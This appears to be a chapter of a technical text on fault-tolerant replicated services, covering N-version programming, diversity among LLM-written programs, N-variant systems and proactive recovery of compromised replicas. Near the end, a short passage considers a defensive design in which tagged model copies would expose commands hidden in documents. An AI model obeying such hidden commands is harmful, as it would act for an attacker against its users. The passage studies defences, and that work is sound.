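The assumption that at most f replicas fail together is easier to justify for hardware, whose parts wear out at different times, than for software. Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues point out in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* that software failures come from design faults. Copies of one program share these faults, so a single request can crash them all and a single exploit can take them all over. The usual remedy is diversity, in which replicas run programs that differ in design, code or configuration, in the hope that they will fail on different inputs.

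### At least four implementations

Suppose an operator splits n replicas equally among k implementations, and an attacker has an exploit that works against every replica of one implementation. The attacker then controls n/k replicas. Protocols such as PBFT need fewer than n/3 faulty replicas, so k must be at least 4.

Twelve replicas, for example, can tolerate three faults. If they are split evenly among three implementations, an exploit against one implementation compromises four replicas, which exceeds the limit. With four implementations, it compromises only three and the service survives, but a broken disk in any other replica would then exceed the limit. A hundred replicas can tolerate 33 faults, so an exploit against one of four equal groups, which compromises 25 replicas, leaves a margin of eight for other failures. Surviving exploits against two implementations at once requires at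 least seven implementations. On a synchronous network with signed messages, where a correct majority is enough, three implementations can survive one exploit.

The calculation has to hold for every layer of software that an attacker could exploit. If four different file servers run on the same operating system, one exploit for that system can compromise all four. A shared cryptographic library or a shared implementation of the agreement protocol creates the same risk. Diversity also makes confidential data easier to steal, because a vulnerability in any one of the four implementations may be enough.

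The calculation also assumes that no two implementations share a vulnerability. This is reasonable only if separately written programs rarely fail together.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

The best-known way of producing different implementations is N-version programming, which Chen and Avizienis proposed in 1978. Several teams write a program from the same specification without communicating, the programs run side by side, and a voter takes the majority output. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed why the versions generally will not fail independently, even if the teams never communicate. Early analyses had assumed independent failures.

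Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. It is high for inputs that most programmers find difficult and low for easy ones. If two versions are written separately, both fail on a given x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs that the system may receive gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

The first term is the probability of joint failure if the versions failed independently. The second is the variance of θ, which is zero if all inputs are equally difficult and positive otherwise. When it is positive, separately written versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

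The difference can be large. Suppose θ is 0.5 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest. A single version then fails on 0.5% of inputs. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together with probability 0.005², or 0.000025. The actual probability is 0.01 × 0.5², or 0.0025, a hundred times higher. The table compares this case with others in which a single version also fails on 0.5% of inputs. In the table, a vote among three versions fails whenever at least two of them fail.

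| Where a version may fail | Two versions both fail | Vote among three fails |
|---|---|---|
| Every input, θ = 0.005 | 0.0025% | 0.0075% |
| 5% of inputs, θ = 0.1 | 0.05% | 0.14% |
| 1% of inputs, θ = 0.5 | 0.25% | 0.5% |
| 0.5% of inputs, θ = 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |

In the third row, voting does no better than a single version. If θ were above 0.5 on the hard inputs, voting would do worse, because the versions that fail would usually outvote those that don't. Eckhardt and Lee therefore derived a condition under which several versions are better than one. The last row describes identical copies, which all fail on the same inputs.

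As with lethal requests, rarity gives no protection, because an attacker can send a hard input deliberately. The risk from an attacker therefore depends on the highest value of θ over all inputs. If a service has four replicas, each running its own version, more than one of them will fail on a hard input from the third row with probability 11/16, or about 69%.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that have to work differently, for instance in different languages or with different algorithms. Method A then has its own difficulty function θ_A and method B has θ_B, and the formula becomes

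P(both fail) = E[θ_A] · E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Suppose each method has a θ of 0.5 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest, and the two sets of hard inputs do not overlap. Two versions written by different methods then never fail together, which is better than independence. If exactly the same inputs are hard for both methods, the formula reduces to Eckhardt and Lee's. The models do not predict how much different programmers' difficulties overlap, so this has to be measured by experiment.

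### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson reported the most famous experiment in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a Pascal program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program had to test radar points against 15 geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests, then ran it on a million more. A program failed a test if any of its 241 output values differed from those of a carefully checked reference program.

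Six of the programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. That excess is about 100 standard deviations, so chance cannot explain it. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found occurred in two or more programs. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at the programs' limited precision. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, allowed for an angle of zero but forgot about 180 degrees. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Programs from different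 universities also shared faults, so a shared teacher was not the explanation.

Testing may catch unusual mistakes more easily than common ones, which would leave the surviving programs more alike. Popov and Littlewood analyse this trade-off in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, where debugging makes each version more reliable but may reduce the diversity between them.

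### How much is left without independence

Some proponents of N-version programming criticised the result, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of making inaccurate statements about the work. The original paper had already addressed several possible objections. The programmers were students, but the most experienced real-time programmer among them wrote a program with several of the common faults. The programs were only 327 to 1,004 lines long, but Knight and Leveson thought that engineers would duplicate only the most critical functions of a large system.

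A more serious objection is that Knight and Leveson imposed no development method on the students. A later experiment by Cai, Lyu and Vouk (2005) supports this objection. According to *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026), the experiment showed that better training, a stable specification and a cleaner development process can greatly reduce the number of coincident failures.

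Defenders also reply that versions do not have to be independent to be useful. Knight and Leveson's own counts support this. Their programs each failed on an average of about 702 of the million tests. Across all possible groups of three, at least two members failed together on an average of about 37 tests, so voting would have reduced failures by a factor of 19. If the programs had failed independently, the factor would have been more than 600. Knight and Leveson claimed that the method might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless, and they advised against relying on it in crucial systems until there was more evidence.

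In 2001, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini reported in *Modelling software design diversity* that there was clear evidence that diversity delivers some gain, but no agreement on how much. They considered the assumption of independence untenable, so an engineer has to measure how strongly the failures of a particular set of versions are related. For the most critical systems, that is impossible in practice. They give the usual requirement for flight control in civil aircraft as 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour, or one in about 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify independence at such levels and that the other arguments for it are too weak to make it an axiom.

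### Versions written by language models

N-version programming was once used mainly in safety-critical systems, because N versions cost about N times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made extra versions cheap. Several groups have tested whether these model-generated versions fail independently.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. The study used 69 combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and each combination wrote one program from the original specification. Forty-eight programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million further tests, 27 of the 48 never failed, but two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected if failures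 were independent.

Most of these failures came from one mistake. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is often larger than the smallest circle that contains them and can be enormous when the points are almost in a line. Several agents made this error, and it appeared in all three languages. Ron and colleagues partly blame the specification for the failures they saw, but here the agents seem to have got the geometry wrong, much as the students had with the angle of 180 degrees.

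Voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. But most of the reduction came from outvoting one bad program, which caused 10,469 failures, more than half the total. The other 47 averaged only about 173. The 1986 programs included a similarly bad one, but the others still averaged about 358 failures, roughly ten times the average for groups of three 1986 programs. The agents' figures are what one would expect if about 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 tests and voting removed almost all other failures.

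A broader test gave a similar result. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs in five languages for 224 contest problems. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests and simulated votes among the rest. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. The share was nearly the same with three programs.

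| Source of the three programs | Share of the possible gain achieved |
|---|---|
| Same model | 27% |
| Different models | 44% |
| Same programming language | 37% |
| Different programming languages | 44% |
| Same style of prompt | 41% |
| Different styles of prompt | 44% |

Using different models thus helped most, and asking one model in different ways helped little. Even so, the most reliable pair of models reached 0.97 when their programs voted together, slightly below the 0.98 that the better of the two reached alone. Nogueira and colleagues left out the largest models of the time, partly because of cost, so newer ones may behave differently.

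The manual inspection matters more for security than the averages, because it found that programs that failed on different tests often had the same underlying fault. On one problem, 34 partly correct programs showed 16 patterns of failure, but most of the programs relied on totals such as the dimensions of a grid and ignored how the values were arranged. These programs would look diverse in ordinary tests, yet an attacker who understood the shared weakness might construct an input that defeats most of them. Failures also coincided more strongly on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, which are an obvious place for an attacker to look.

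Almeida and colleagues obtained more encouraging results by combining programs written by people with programs written by language models. They took three programming-contest problems for which people had submitted thousands of solutions before language models existed, and had 14 models write solutions to them. On 3,725 of the 5,000 test cases for one problem, people's programs failed about 43% of the time, while commercial models' programs failed about 2.5% of the time. Pairing a human program with a model's program generally reduced joint failures more than pairing two programs of the same kind. In some groups, the human and model programs failed together less often than independent programs would have, which is the negative covariance that Littlewood and Miller's model allows.

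These gains are hard to apply to replicated services. Almeida and colleagues count a pair as failing only if both programs fail, which suits a reactor protection system in which either program can order a shutdown. If two replicas of a ledger disagree, someone still has to determine which is right. The largest ratios are also unreliable. One pairing of human programs with programs from smaller, openly available models reduced failures by a factor of 2.9 million, but Almeida and colleagues warn that almost all of the pair's reliability came from the human program.

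The two studies also differ on how much using different programming languages helps. Almeida and colleagues found that it could reduce joint failures many times over, while Nogueira and colleagues found only a modest benefit. Nogueira and colleagues' result is probably more reliable because it rests on 224 problems instead of three. Almeida and colleagues measured their largest effects among programs that hardly ever fail, where, as they acknowledge, a single remaining kind of fault can distort the figures.

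### Combining programs that already exist

Several companies and communities have already written separate implementations of some services, such as file systems. Replicating a service across these implementations costs much less than commissioning new ones, but they rarely behave identically. Two file servers may list a directory in different orders or identify the same file by different internal numbers. Both servers are correct, but a client waiting for f + 1 matching replies would not get them.

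Rodrigues, Castro and Liskov solved this in *BASE* (2001) by defining a common, abstract version of the service. For a file system, the abstract version specifies how to number files and order directory listings. Each replica runs an ordinary implementation behind a wrapper, code that translates requests and replies between the implementation and the abstract version. PBFT still orders the requests, and the replies from correct replicas match.

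The wrapper also translates the stored data. Replicas normally repair themselves by copying a saved state from the others, which is impossible if each implementation stores files in its own format. Under BASE, a replica obtains the abstract state and converts it into its own format. The journal version of *BASE* (Castro, Rodrigues and Liskov) explains that this lets the operator repair each replica periodically from the state that correct replicas hold.

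In his thesis, *Combining Abstraction with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance*, Rodrigues calls the approach "opportunistic N-version programming". It works only if suitable implementations exist and behave similarly enough to share an abstract version. The wrappers are also new code, and if one programmer writes them all, they may share a mistake. But they are far smaller than the programs they surround, which leaves less room for mistakes.

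### Choosing operating systems from vulnerability records

An operator who wants four operating systems with no vulnerability in common can consult public records of known vulnerabilities. Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2014), in *Analysis of Operating System Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance*, examined 18 years of entries in the US National Vulnerability Database for 11 operating systems. They found few shared vulnerabilities for several combinations of systems. Systems with a common ancestry, such as successive versions of Windows, share many more.

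The evidence has limits, some of which Garcia, Bessani and colleagues acknowledge. The database contains only reported vulnerabilities. An entry does not show whether an attacker could use the vulnerability to take over a machine, and it may omit other systems that have the same flaw. Past counts can become misleading if two projects later adopt the same library.

A fixed choice of systems can thus become unsafe as researchers discover new holes. Garcia, Bessani and Neves (2019) built Lazarus to keep the choice up to date. It works in a cycle:

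1. It collects new reports from public sources, including the vulnerability database and a catalogue of working exploits.
2. It groups reports with similar descriptions, since separate entries may describe the same weakness in different systems.
3. It estimates the risk that the current replicas have a weakness in common.
4. If the risk is too high, it replaces a replica with one that runs a different system.

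The prototype supported 17 operating system versions. In tests against historical vulnerability data, its way of choosing replicas reduced the number of cases in which an attacker could have compromised too many of them. Lazarus gives the operator some evidence that no more than f replicas will be compromised, whereas most earlier work on Byzantine fault tolerance had assumed that replicas were diverse without providing a way to make them so. But it can act only on published vulnerabilities. An attacker who knows of an undisclosed vulnerability shared by two of the four operating systems can compromise both replicas before Lazarus has any data that would prompt it to replace one.

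## Variants built so that one input cannot defeat them all

Separately written programs may share an undiscovered weakness, so an operator can only estimate how often one input will defeat several of them. Against some kinds of attack, a designer can do better by automatically transforming a single program into variants that differ in a chosen way. *N-Variant Systems* (Cox, Evans and colleagues, 2006) showed how to choose the difference so that any attack of a stated kind that succeeds on one variant must fail visibly on another. In Littlewood and Miller's model, this is the favourable case in which the two variants' sets of hard inputs do not overlap, but the designer arranges this in advance instead of measuring it afterwards.

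### Two variants with no address in common

In an N-variant system, a component called the polygrapher copies each input to all the variants, and a monitor compares what they do. To a client, the system looks like one server.

The simplest variation is in memory addresses. A program keeps its code and data at numbered places in memory, and some bugs let an attacker make the program read or write at an address the attacker supplies. Address-space partitioning creates two variants, P0 and P1, that have no valid address in common. For example, every address in P0 could start with the bit 0 and every address in P1 with the bit 1. The prototype loads the two variants at different starting addresses and limits the size of P0's data area so it cannot grow into P1's.

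Suppose addresses run from 0 to 999. P0 uses the lower half and P1 the upper half, and each item in P1 is 500 addresses higher than in P0. The value the attacker wants to overwrite is at 123 in P0 and at 623 in P1.

- On an ordinary request, each variant uses its own address for the value, and both give the same reply.
- If the attack contains the address 123, it may succeed on P0. P1 tries to write to 123 too, but it has no memory there, and the operating system stops it.
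- If the attack contains 623, P1 may fall to the attacker and P0 crashes.

The monitor must act before the compromised variant does damage. A program can normally affect the outside world only through system calls, which are requests to the operating system for actions such as writing a file or sending data. Cox and colleagues modified the Linux kernel so that the first variant to make a system call waits for the other to make an equivalent one. The kernel then performs the call once and gives both variants the result. If one variant is compromised, the other has crashed and cannot make the matching call, so the kernel never carries out the compromised variant's request.

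Cox and colleagues tried this on a small server with a deliberate bug, using an earlier prototype that compared the variants' replies. They could tailor an attack to either variant, but each attack crashed the other variant.

### No secret to steal

Operating systems commonly load programs at random addresses, which also makes attacks of this kind harder. An attacker who guesses an address wrong usually only crashes the program. But the protection lasts only as long as the layout stays secret, and attackers have discovered it by guessing repeatedly or by tricking the program into revealing an address. Restarting the program with a new random layout only forces them to discover the new one.

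Partitioning the address space does not rely on secrecy. An attacker who knows both layouts and has a copy of each variant still cannot find an address that is valid in both. The layouts therefore need to differ by only one bit, whereas a random layout needs many possible positions to make guessing slow.

### The two properties

The argument depends on two properties. Let S be the state of the original program and T(S, p) its state after input p. Variant v has state S_v and transition function T_v, and a function C_v translates S_v back into the original program's state. For P1 in the small example, C_v subtracts 500 from every address.

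- **Normal equivalence:** if C_v(S_v) = S, then C_v(T_v(S_v, p)) = T(S, p) for every variant v and every normal transition.
- **Detection:** if the variants are in equivalent normal states and an input p in the stated class compromises one of them, then p puts at least one other variant into a state that the monitor recognises as an alarm.

If the variants start in equivalent states and every normal step keeps them equivalent, they stay equivalent until an attack arrives, and the detection property then applies.

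Detection fails if the variants are not equivalent. If the program branched on whether some address was above 500, the two variants would take different branches without raising an alarm. An attacker might then craft the next input to reach the vulnerable code in P0 but harmless code in P1, compromising P0 while P1 runs normally.

Cox and colleagues concede that a full proof of equivalence is unlikely to be feasible for real software. Checking the complete state after every instruction would be too slow, so their prototype compares the variants at each system call and relies on informal arguments for what happens in between. The guarantee is therefore proven for an ideal system but is weaker for a running server.

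### Tagged instructions

Other attacks insert the attacker's own machine code into a program. Cox and colleagues countered these by putting a tag in front of every instruction, 10101010 in one variant and 01010101 in the other. A software layer checks each tag and removes it before the instruction reaches the processor. An injected instruction cannot carry the right tag for both variants. The tags disrupted an existing exploit in a test with the Apache web server and a version of the OpenSSL library that had a known vulnerability.

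Running the variants on two different types of processor seems stronger. Most malicious code for one would be invalid on the other, but it is difficult to prove this for all malicious code. Cox and colleagues mention a winning entry in a 1984 programming contest, a single array of bytes that was valid machine code on both the VAX and the PDP-11 and did something different on each. Voulimeneas, Parzefall and colleagues (2019) built a system, described in *DMON*, whose variants run on x86-64 and ARMv8 processors. These variants differ in many respects at once, but it is still difficult to prove that no malicious code would be valid on both.

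Applying both the address and tag variations to the same two variants is unsafe, because the combination can undermine the argument for each. For every class of attack, some pair of variants must differ only in the property varied to detect it. Three variants are enough for two variations: a base version, one that differs from it only in its addresses, and one that differs from it only in its tags. In general, n variations of this kind need n + 1 variants.

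### Attacks and errors outside the class

Partitioning catches attacks that directly supply an absolute address, but not those that use only the distance between two places in memory, because that distance is the same in both variants. It may also miss an attacker who can change part of an existing address without changing the first bit. Attacks that corrupt only the program's data, and not its sequence of instructions, succeed if the same corruption works in every variant.

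Later systems added variations to cover more classes of attack. *Security through Redundant Data Diversity*, by Nguyen-Tuong, Evans and colleagues, extended the method to one class of data corruption. Volckaert, Coppens and De Sutter placed only the variants' code at separate addresses, which lets each variant use the full range of addresses. But each class needs its own variation, so a designer has to think of the class first. *Divide and Conquer*, by Vinck, Jacobs and colleagues (2025), lists a suitable variation for each of several types of memory attack, but its prototype varies only the code layout and so has no defence against attacks that work purely on data.

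Comparing the variants does not reveal errors in the program's logic or specification, because all the variants come from the same source code. The UK flight-plan program mistook Deauville for Devil's Lake because of missing logic, and it would have done so wherever it was loaded in memory. Separately written programs might disagree in such cases, so Cox and colleagues suggest combining the methods. Two partitioned copies of Apache on Linux would certainly expose the kind of attack that partitioning is designed to detect, and a different web server on Windows might expose some of the others.

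Giving replicas separate address ranges can also catch some accidental faults, and *Divergent Multi-Version Execution* (2026) proposes it for safety-critical embedded systems. If the same faulty address appears in every replica, identical replicas all go wrong together, but replicas with separate ranges do not. This works only for numbers that a program uses as addresses, since a wrong temperature or velocity would look the same in every replica.

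### An alarm instead of a majority

When two variants diverge, the monitor can detect a problem but cannot determine which variant to trust. In an address attack, the variant that crashes is the one the attacker failed to compromise, and the one still running may be under the attacker's control. A conventional backup arrangement, which switches to whichever machine still works, could therefore give the attacker control of the service.

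Adding variants doesn't produce a useful vote. If four variants use separate address ranges, an address supplied by an attack is valid in at most one of them, and the other three crash. Four PBFT replicas can tolerate only one fault, so the attack in effect becomes a query of death, a request that stops the service by crashing its replicas.

Cox and colleagues count this as a success, since an attack that could have stolen or altered data now causes an outage at worst. That trade-off is good for a database of medical records but poor for a flight computer. The attacker can also cause another outage after every restart by sending the same input again. A server that stores nothing between requests can restart immediately. For a server that does store data, Cox and colleagues suggest adding a variant that receives each input only after the others have processed it safely, but they leave open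 how long the delay should be.

### False alarms and trusted parts

Harmless differences between variants can also set off the alarm. Cox and colleagues' first prototype ran the variants on separate machines, and a web page that included the time or the machine's network address could make them disagree. Performing each system call once and sharing the result removes most such differences. Programs that do several things at once remain a problem because two variants may interleave the same tasks in different orders. *Multi-Variant Execution of Parallel Programs* (2016) calls this a big weakness of existing secure systems, and according to Vinck and colleagues, even the best current ones cannot reliably prevent all harmless divergence. Each false alarm interrupts the service just as an attack would, but relaxing the comparison to avoid false alarms gives attackers more room to make the variants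 diverge unnoticed.

The guarantee also assumes that the polygrapher, the monitor, the tool that produces the variants and the shared operating system all work correctly. Varying the program does not protect against bugs in these components. Placing the monitor in the operating system's kernel makes it fast and hard for a compromised variant to reach, but a bug in it then endangers the whole machine. Running the monitor as an ordinary separate process is less dangerous but slower.

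### Measured costs

Running a program twice takes about twice the computation, but the slowdown users see depends on how busy the machine is. On a lightly loaded web server, Cox and colleagues' partitioned variants took about 18% longer to answer a request, because most of the time was spent on input and output that the kernel performed only once. At full load, throughput fell by 48%.

In *Secure and Efficient Application Monitoring and Replication*, Volckaert, Coppens and colleagues describe ReMon, which reduces monitoring overhead by strictly comparing only the system calls that matter for security. They report near-native speeds on server benchmarks, but ReMon still duplicates the whole program and so needs spare processors and memory.

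Two recent systems duplicate only the parts of a program that handle untrusted input. *sMVX* (Yeoh, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used 20% fewer processor cycles and 49% less memory on its test servers than full duplication would, and it stopped an attack on a real vulnerability in the Nginx web server. But it ran slowly, largely because it creates a new variant each time the program enters a protected part and must then find and correct all the addresses stored in memory. On one server, copying the process took about 15 microseconds and searching its main data area for addresses took about 13,000. Vinck and colleagues' system avoids much of this work by suspending the second variant between uses.

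| System | What runs twice | Measured effect on web servers |
|---|---|---|
| Cox and colleagues, address partitioning | Whole program | 48% less throughput at full load |
| Cox and colleagues, instruction tags | Whole program | 63% less throughput at full load |
| Yeoh and colleagues | Selected functions | Overhead of 266% on Nginx, 223% on Lighttpd |
| Vinck and colleagues | Selected functions | 3% less throughput on Nginx, 29% less on Lighttpd |

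The tests used different machines and workloads, so only large differences in the table mean much.

Partial duplication also weakens the protection. In Vinck and colleagues' fastest Nginx configuration, the code that sends replies ran in a single variant, so an attacker could obtain addresses from a reply that ReMon would have blocked. The attack still failed at a later step, because the second variant had not received the attacker's change to memory. Vinck and colleagues then switched on a tool that automatically translates addresses for the second variant. It translated the attacker's addresses along with the program's own, so the attack succeeded in both variants. They warn against using the tool in production.

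These systems have been used little, if at all, outside research. Vinck and colleagues attribute this to the extra resources the systems require and to the frequent need for a program's full source code.

### Conditions for variants of a learned model

An easy way to make equivalent variants of a neural network is to renumber its internal units, together with their connections. This changes where each number is stored but not what the network computes. Such variants would help against memory attacks on the software that runs the model, but not against bad inputs to the model itself, because every variant would give the same unacceptable answer.

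Address partitioning avoids this problem because the variants have to agree only on normal inputs. A memory attack pushes the program outside the rules of its programming language, where its behaviour depends on memory layout, which does not affect normal operation. A neural network has no comparable boundary, because it processes a bad input with the same arithmetic as any other.

To keep one input from defeating every variant of a model, the designer would have to find a property that a stated class of bad inputs depends on but good answers do not. The designer would then have to make two variants that differ in that property and show that no input in the class can defeat both. The monitor that compares their outputs would also have to distinguish a real disagreement from two wordings of the same answer.

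Instruction tags could perhaps be adapted to language models by running two copies of a model, each of which accepts only commands that carry its own tag and raises an alarm at any other. A command hidden in a document could then satisfy one copy only by alarming the other. In Cox and colleagues' system, however, conventional code checks the tag on every instruction, and it is always clear what counts as an instruction. A model would have to recognise commands in ordinary language, and if it learned to do so from examples, one cleverly worded input might fool both copies. The designer would then still need to measure how often the copies fail together.

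## Recovering replicas before too many are compromised

PBFT's original guarantee holds only if no more than f replicas become faulty over the system's lifetime. This becomes less likely the longer the service runs, because an attacker can keep control of one compromised replica while working on the next. Diversity slows the attacker down, but only in proportion to f. Platania, Obenshain and colleagues (2014), in *Towards a Practical Survivable Intrusion Tolerant Replication System*, point out that defeating f + 1 different replicas takes f + 1 different attacks. With four replicas, f is 1, so two attacks are enough.

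Proactive recovery restores every replica on a schedule, so that an attacker loses old replicas while gaining new ones. The schedule includes replicas that nobody suspects, because a compromised replica can follow the protocol perfectly until the attacker controls enough others.

### The mobile adversary

In 1991, Ostrovsky and Yung's *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks* modelled an attacker who spreads through a synchronous network like a computer virus. In every round, the attacker infects machines at the same rate as the defenders detect infections. At most a constant fraction of the machines is infected in any one round, but every machine may be infected at some point. An attacker limited in this way is called a mobile adversary.

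Without recovery, a system can tolerate at most f faulty replicas over its lifetime. Against a mobile adversary, which compromises different replicas over time, periodic recovery changes that limit to f in any window of vulnerability. The window is roughly the longest time a replica can stay compromised before recovery cleans it. In a four-replica service with f = 1, every replica could be compromised over a year without harming the service, provided no two were compromised within the same window.

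Suppose an attacker needs ten days to break into each of four replicas, works on one at a time, and must control two at once to defeat the system. Without recovery, the attacker controls the first replica on day 10 and the second on day 20, when the system's guarantees no longer hold. If every replica recovers once a week, the first is clean again by day 17 and the attacker never controls two at once. If each recovers every two weeks, the first may stay compromised until day 24, so the system may fail on day 20.

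This example assumes that breaking into the first replica again would take another ten days. But if the attacker spent the first ten days finding a bug, and the replica restarts with the same bug, the attacker can break in again within minutes. By day 20 the attacker has a working exploit for each of two replicas and can use both at once, however often the replicas recover. If all four replicas run the same program, the attacker can use the first exploit to take over the second replica minutes after the first, and recovery doesn't help.

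Recovery also cannot undo theft, so confidential data needs other protection, such as splitting a secret into shares and refreshing them.

### How a replica recovers

Castro and Liskov, in *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System*, presented the first system that proactively recovers Byzantine replicas, and their 2002 article describes it in detail. The main difficulty is that the attacker may control the software that should carry out the recovery. Each machine therefore needs some hardware that an attacker cannot alter without physical access: a watchdog timer, a small read-only memory, and a cryptographic coprocessor that signs messages without revealing its key. Recovery then proceeds as follows:

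1. The timer interrupts the machine and hands control to a recovery monitor stored in the read-only memory. If the replica is the leader, it first asks the others to move to the next one.
2. The monitor saves the replica's data to disk and reboots the machine. It checks the operating system and service code against digests, or short fingerprints, in the read-only memory. If the code on disk does not match, it fetches a correct copy from the other replicas.
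3. The replica replaces the keys that authenticate messages sent to it, and the coprocessor signs the announcement. An attacker who copied the old keys can no longer use them to impersonate other machines to it.
4. The replica sends the others a recovery request, which they order like any client's request. When they execute it, they change their own keys too. They reject requests that come too soon after the last one, so a compromised replica cannot keep them busy with recoveries.
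5. The replica checks its data against the state that the others hold, and fetches any pages that are corrupt or out of date. It compares digests of large blocks before going down to individual pages, which limits how much it has to transfer.

A recovering replica may be healthy, and wiping its data could then push the number of faulty replicas over the limit. The replica therefore keeps its data and resumes processing requests soon after it reboots. Because the data may be corrupt, it sends no messages above a certain sequence number until it has a saved state that the other replicas confirm.

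New keys also stop an attacker from accumulating false messages. Suppose the attacker controls replica 2 in the morning and replica 3 in the afternoon, and makes each send the same false message. A healthy replica that kept the morning's message would count two false messages towards a quorum of three, although only one replica was faulty at any time. Castro and Liskov's replicas therefore discard incomplete sets of messages whenever they change keys.

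### The window of vulnerability

Castro and Liskov's system keeps its guarantees if at most f replicas fail within any period of length

Tv = 2Tk + Tr.

Tk is the longest time between key changes, and Tr is the longest time from a replica's failure to its recovery. The first term is needed because a quorum's messages may span up to 2Tk. Tr depends mainly on the recovery timer, since a replica that fails just after one recovery is not recovered until the next one.

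The timer cannot run arbitrarily fast. At most f of the 3f + 1 replicas recover at once, so they need four turns, and the interval between recoveries must be at least four times as long as one recovery takes. Castro and Liskov measured the result on their replicated file system with four replicas and a key change every 15 seconds:

| | 205 MB of data, 30-second reboot | 205 MB of data, 1-second reboot | 1 GB of data, 30-second reboot |
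|---|---|---|---|
| Longest recovery | 43 seconds | 13 seconds | 144 seconds |
| Interval between a replica's recoveries | 3.5 minutes | 1 minute | 10 minutes |
| Window of vulnerability | 4 minutes | 1.5 minutes | 10.5 minutes |
| Slowdown compared with no recovery | 16% | 27% | 2% |

With 205 MB of data, the 30-second reboot took most of the recovery time. With 1 GB, checking and fetching the data took 107 seconds of the 144-second recovery. A service with far more data would need a longer window or a quicker check. Castro and Liskov suggest keeping a write-protected backup so that a replica has to check only the pages that have changed since the backup.

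These figures measure the overhead of recovery, not how well it resists an attack. Castro and Liskov simulated the protected hardware in software and each reboot by making the replica sleep for 1 or 30 seconds. A four-minute window would stop an attacker who needs hours of manual work to compromise each replica, but not a program that tries the same exploit on all four within seconds.

### Six replicas instead of four

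A replica that is rebooting cannot vote. If one of the other three is faulty and does not respond, only two remain, and PBFT needs three. The service is still safe, but it stalls until the reboot ends.

To keep the service available while replicas recover, Sousa, Bessani and colleagues use n ≥ 3f + 2k + 1 replicas in *Highly Available Intrusion-Tolerant Services with Proactive-Reactive Recovery*, where f is the number of faulty replicas tolerated and k is the number that may recover at the same time. The bound follows from the quorum arithmetic behind PBFT. A quorum can have at most n − f − k members, because f replicas may be silent while k are recovering. Two quorums of that size share at least n − 2f − 2k members, which must be more than f so that at least one of them is correct.

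For f = 1 and k = 1, this gives six replicas and quorums of four, so any two quorums share at least two members. Five replicas would allow quorums of only three, and two of those might share only one member, which could be faulty.

Whether two more machines are worthwhile depends on how long recovery takes and how much delay users can tolerate. Platania and colleagues calculate that, in a system with a lot of data, recovering the leader could delay requests by hours with 3f + 1 replicas, but by less than a second with 3f + 2k + 1. A service that recovers in 43 seconds and can tolerate short interruptions may not need the extra machines.

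Sousa and colleagues also let replicas trigger recoveries between scheduled ones. If f + 1 replicas report proof that another is faulty, it recovers immediately. If they only suspect it, the replica waits for a reserved slot, because it may be healthy and recovering it immediately could leave too many replicas out of service at once. Requiring f + 1 reports stops faulty replicas from forcing recoveries by themselves.

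The reserved slots lengthen the full recovery cycle from 10 minutes to 20 in the paper's example of four replicas that take 150 seconds each. An attacker can therefore keep a compromised replica longer if it behaves correctly, but loses it sooner if it visibly misbehaves.

### When the attacker can delay recovery

Periodic recovery depends on time, but PBFT is meant to be safe even on a network with no limit on delays. *On the Resilience of Intrusion-Tolerant Distributed Systems* shows that the two conflict. In a purely asynchronous system, nothing guarantees that any task, including recovery, finishes before more than the assumed number of replicas have failed. For example, a compromised replica can slow its own clock to delay its recovery until the attacker has taken over others. Sousa, Neves and Veríssimo (2005), in *How Resilient are Distributed f Fault/Intrusion-Tolerant Systems?*, described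 an attack of this kind on the recovery scheme of CODEX, a system for storing and distributing secrets.

Castro and Liskov's design escapes part of this objection, because software cannot slow its watchdog timer. But a recovering replica must still exchange messages with the other replicas, and an attacker can delay those messages by flooding the network. Castro and Liskov concede that they cannot guarantee a limit on Tv during such an attack. They propose that replicas time each recovery and alert an administrator if it takes too long. The administrator could then suspend the service and finish the recovery over a private network.

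Sousa, Bessani and colleagues build the private network in from the start. Each replica has a small trusted component that runs on a reliable clock, and an isolated network connects these components. Together, the components and their network form a subsystem called a wormhole. The service can remain asynchronous, while the wormhole starts each recovery on time and limits how long it may take. This approach is stronger because it does not depend on an administrator reacting before the next replica is compromised.

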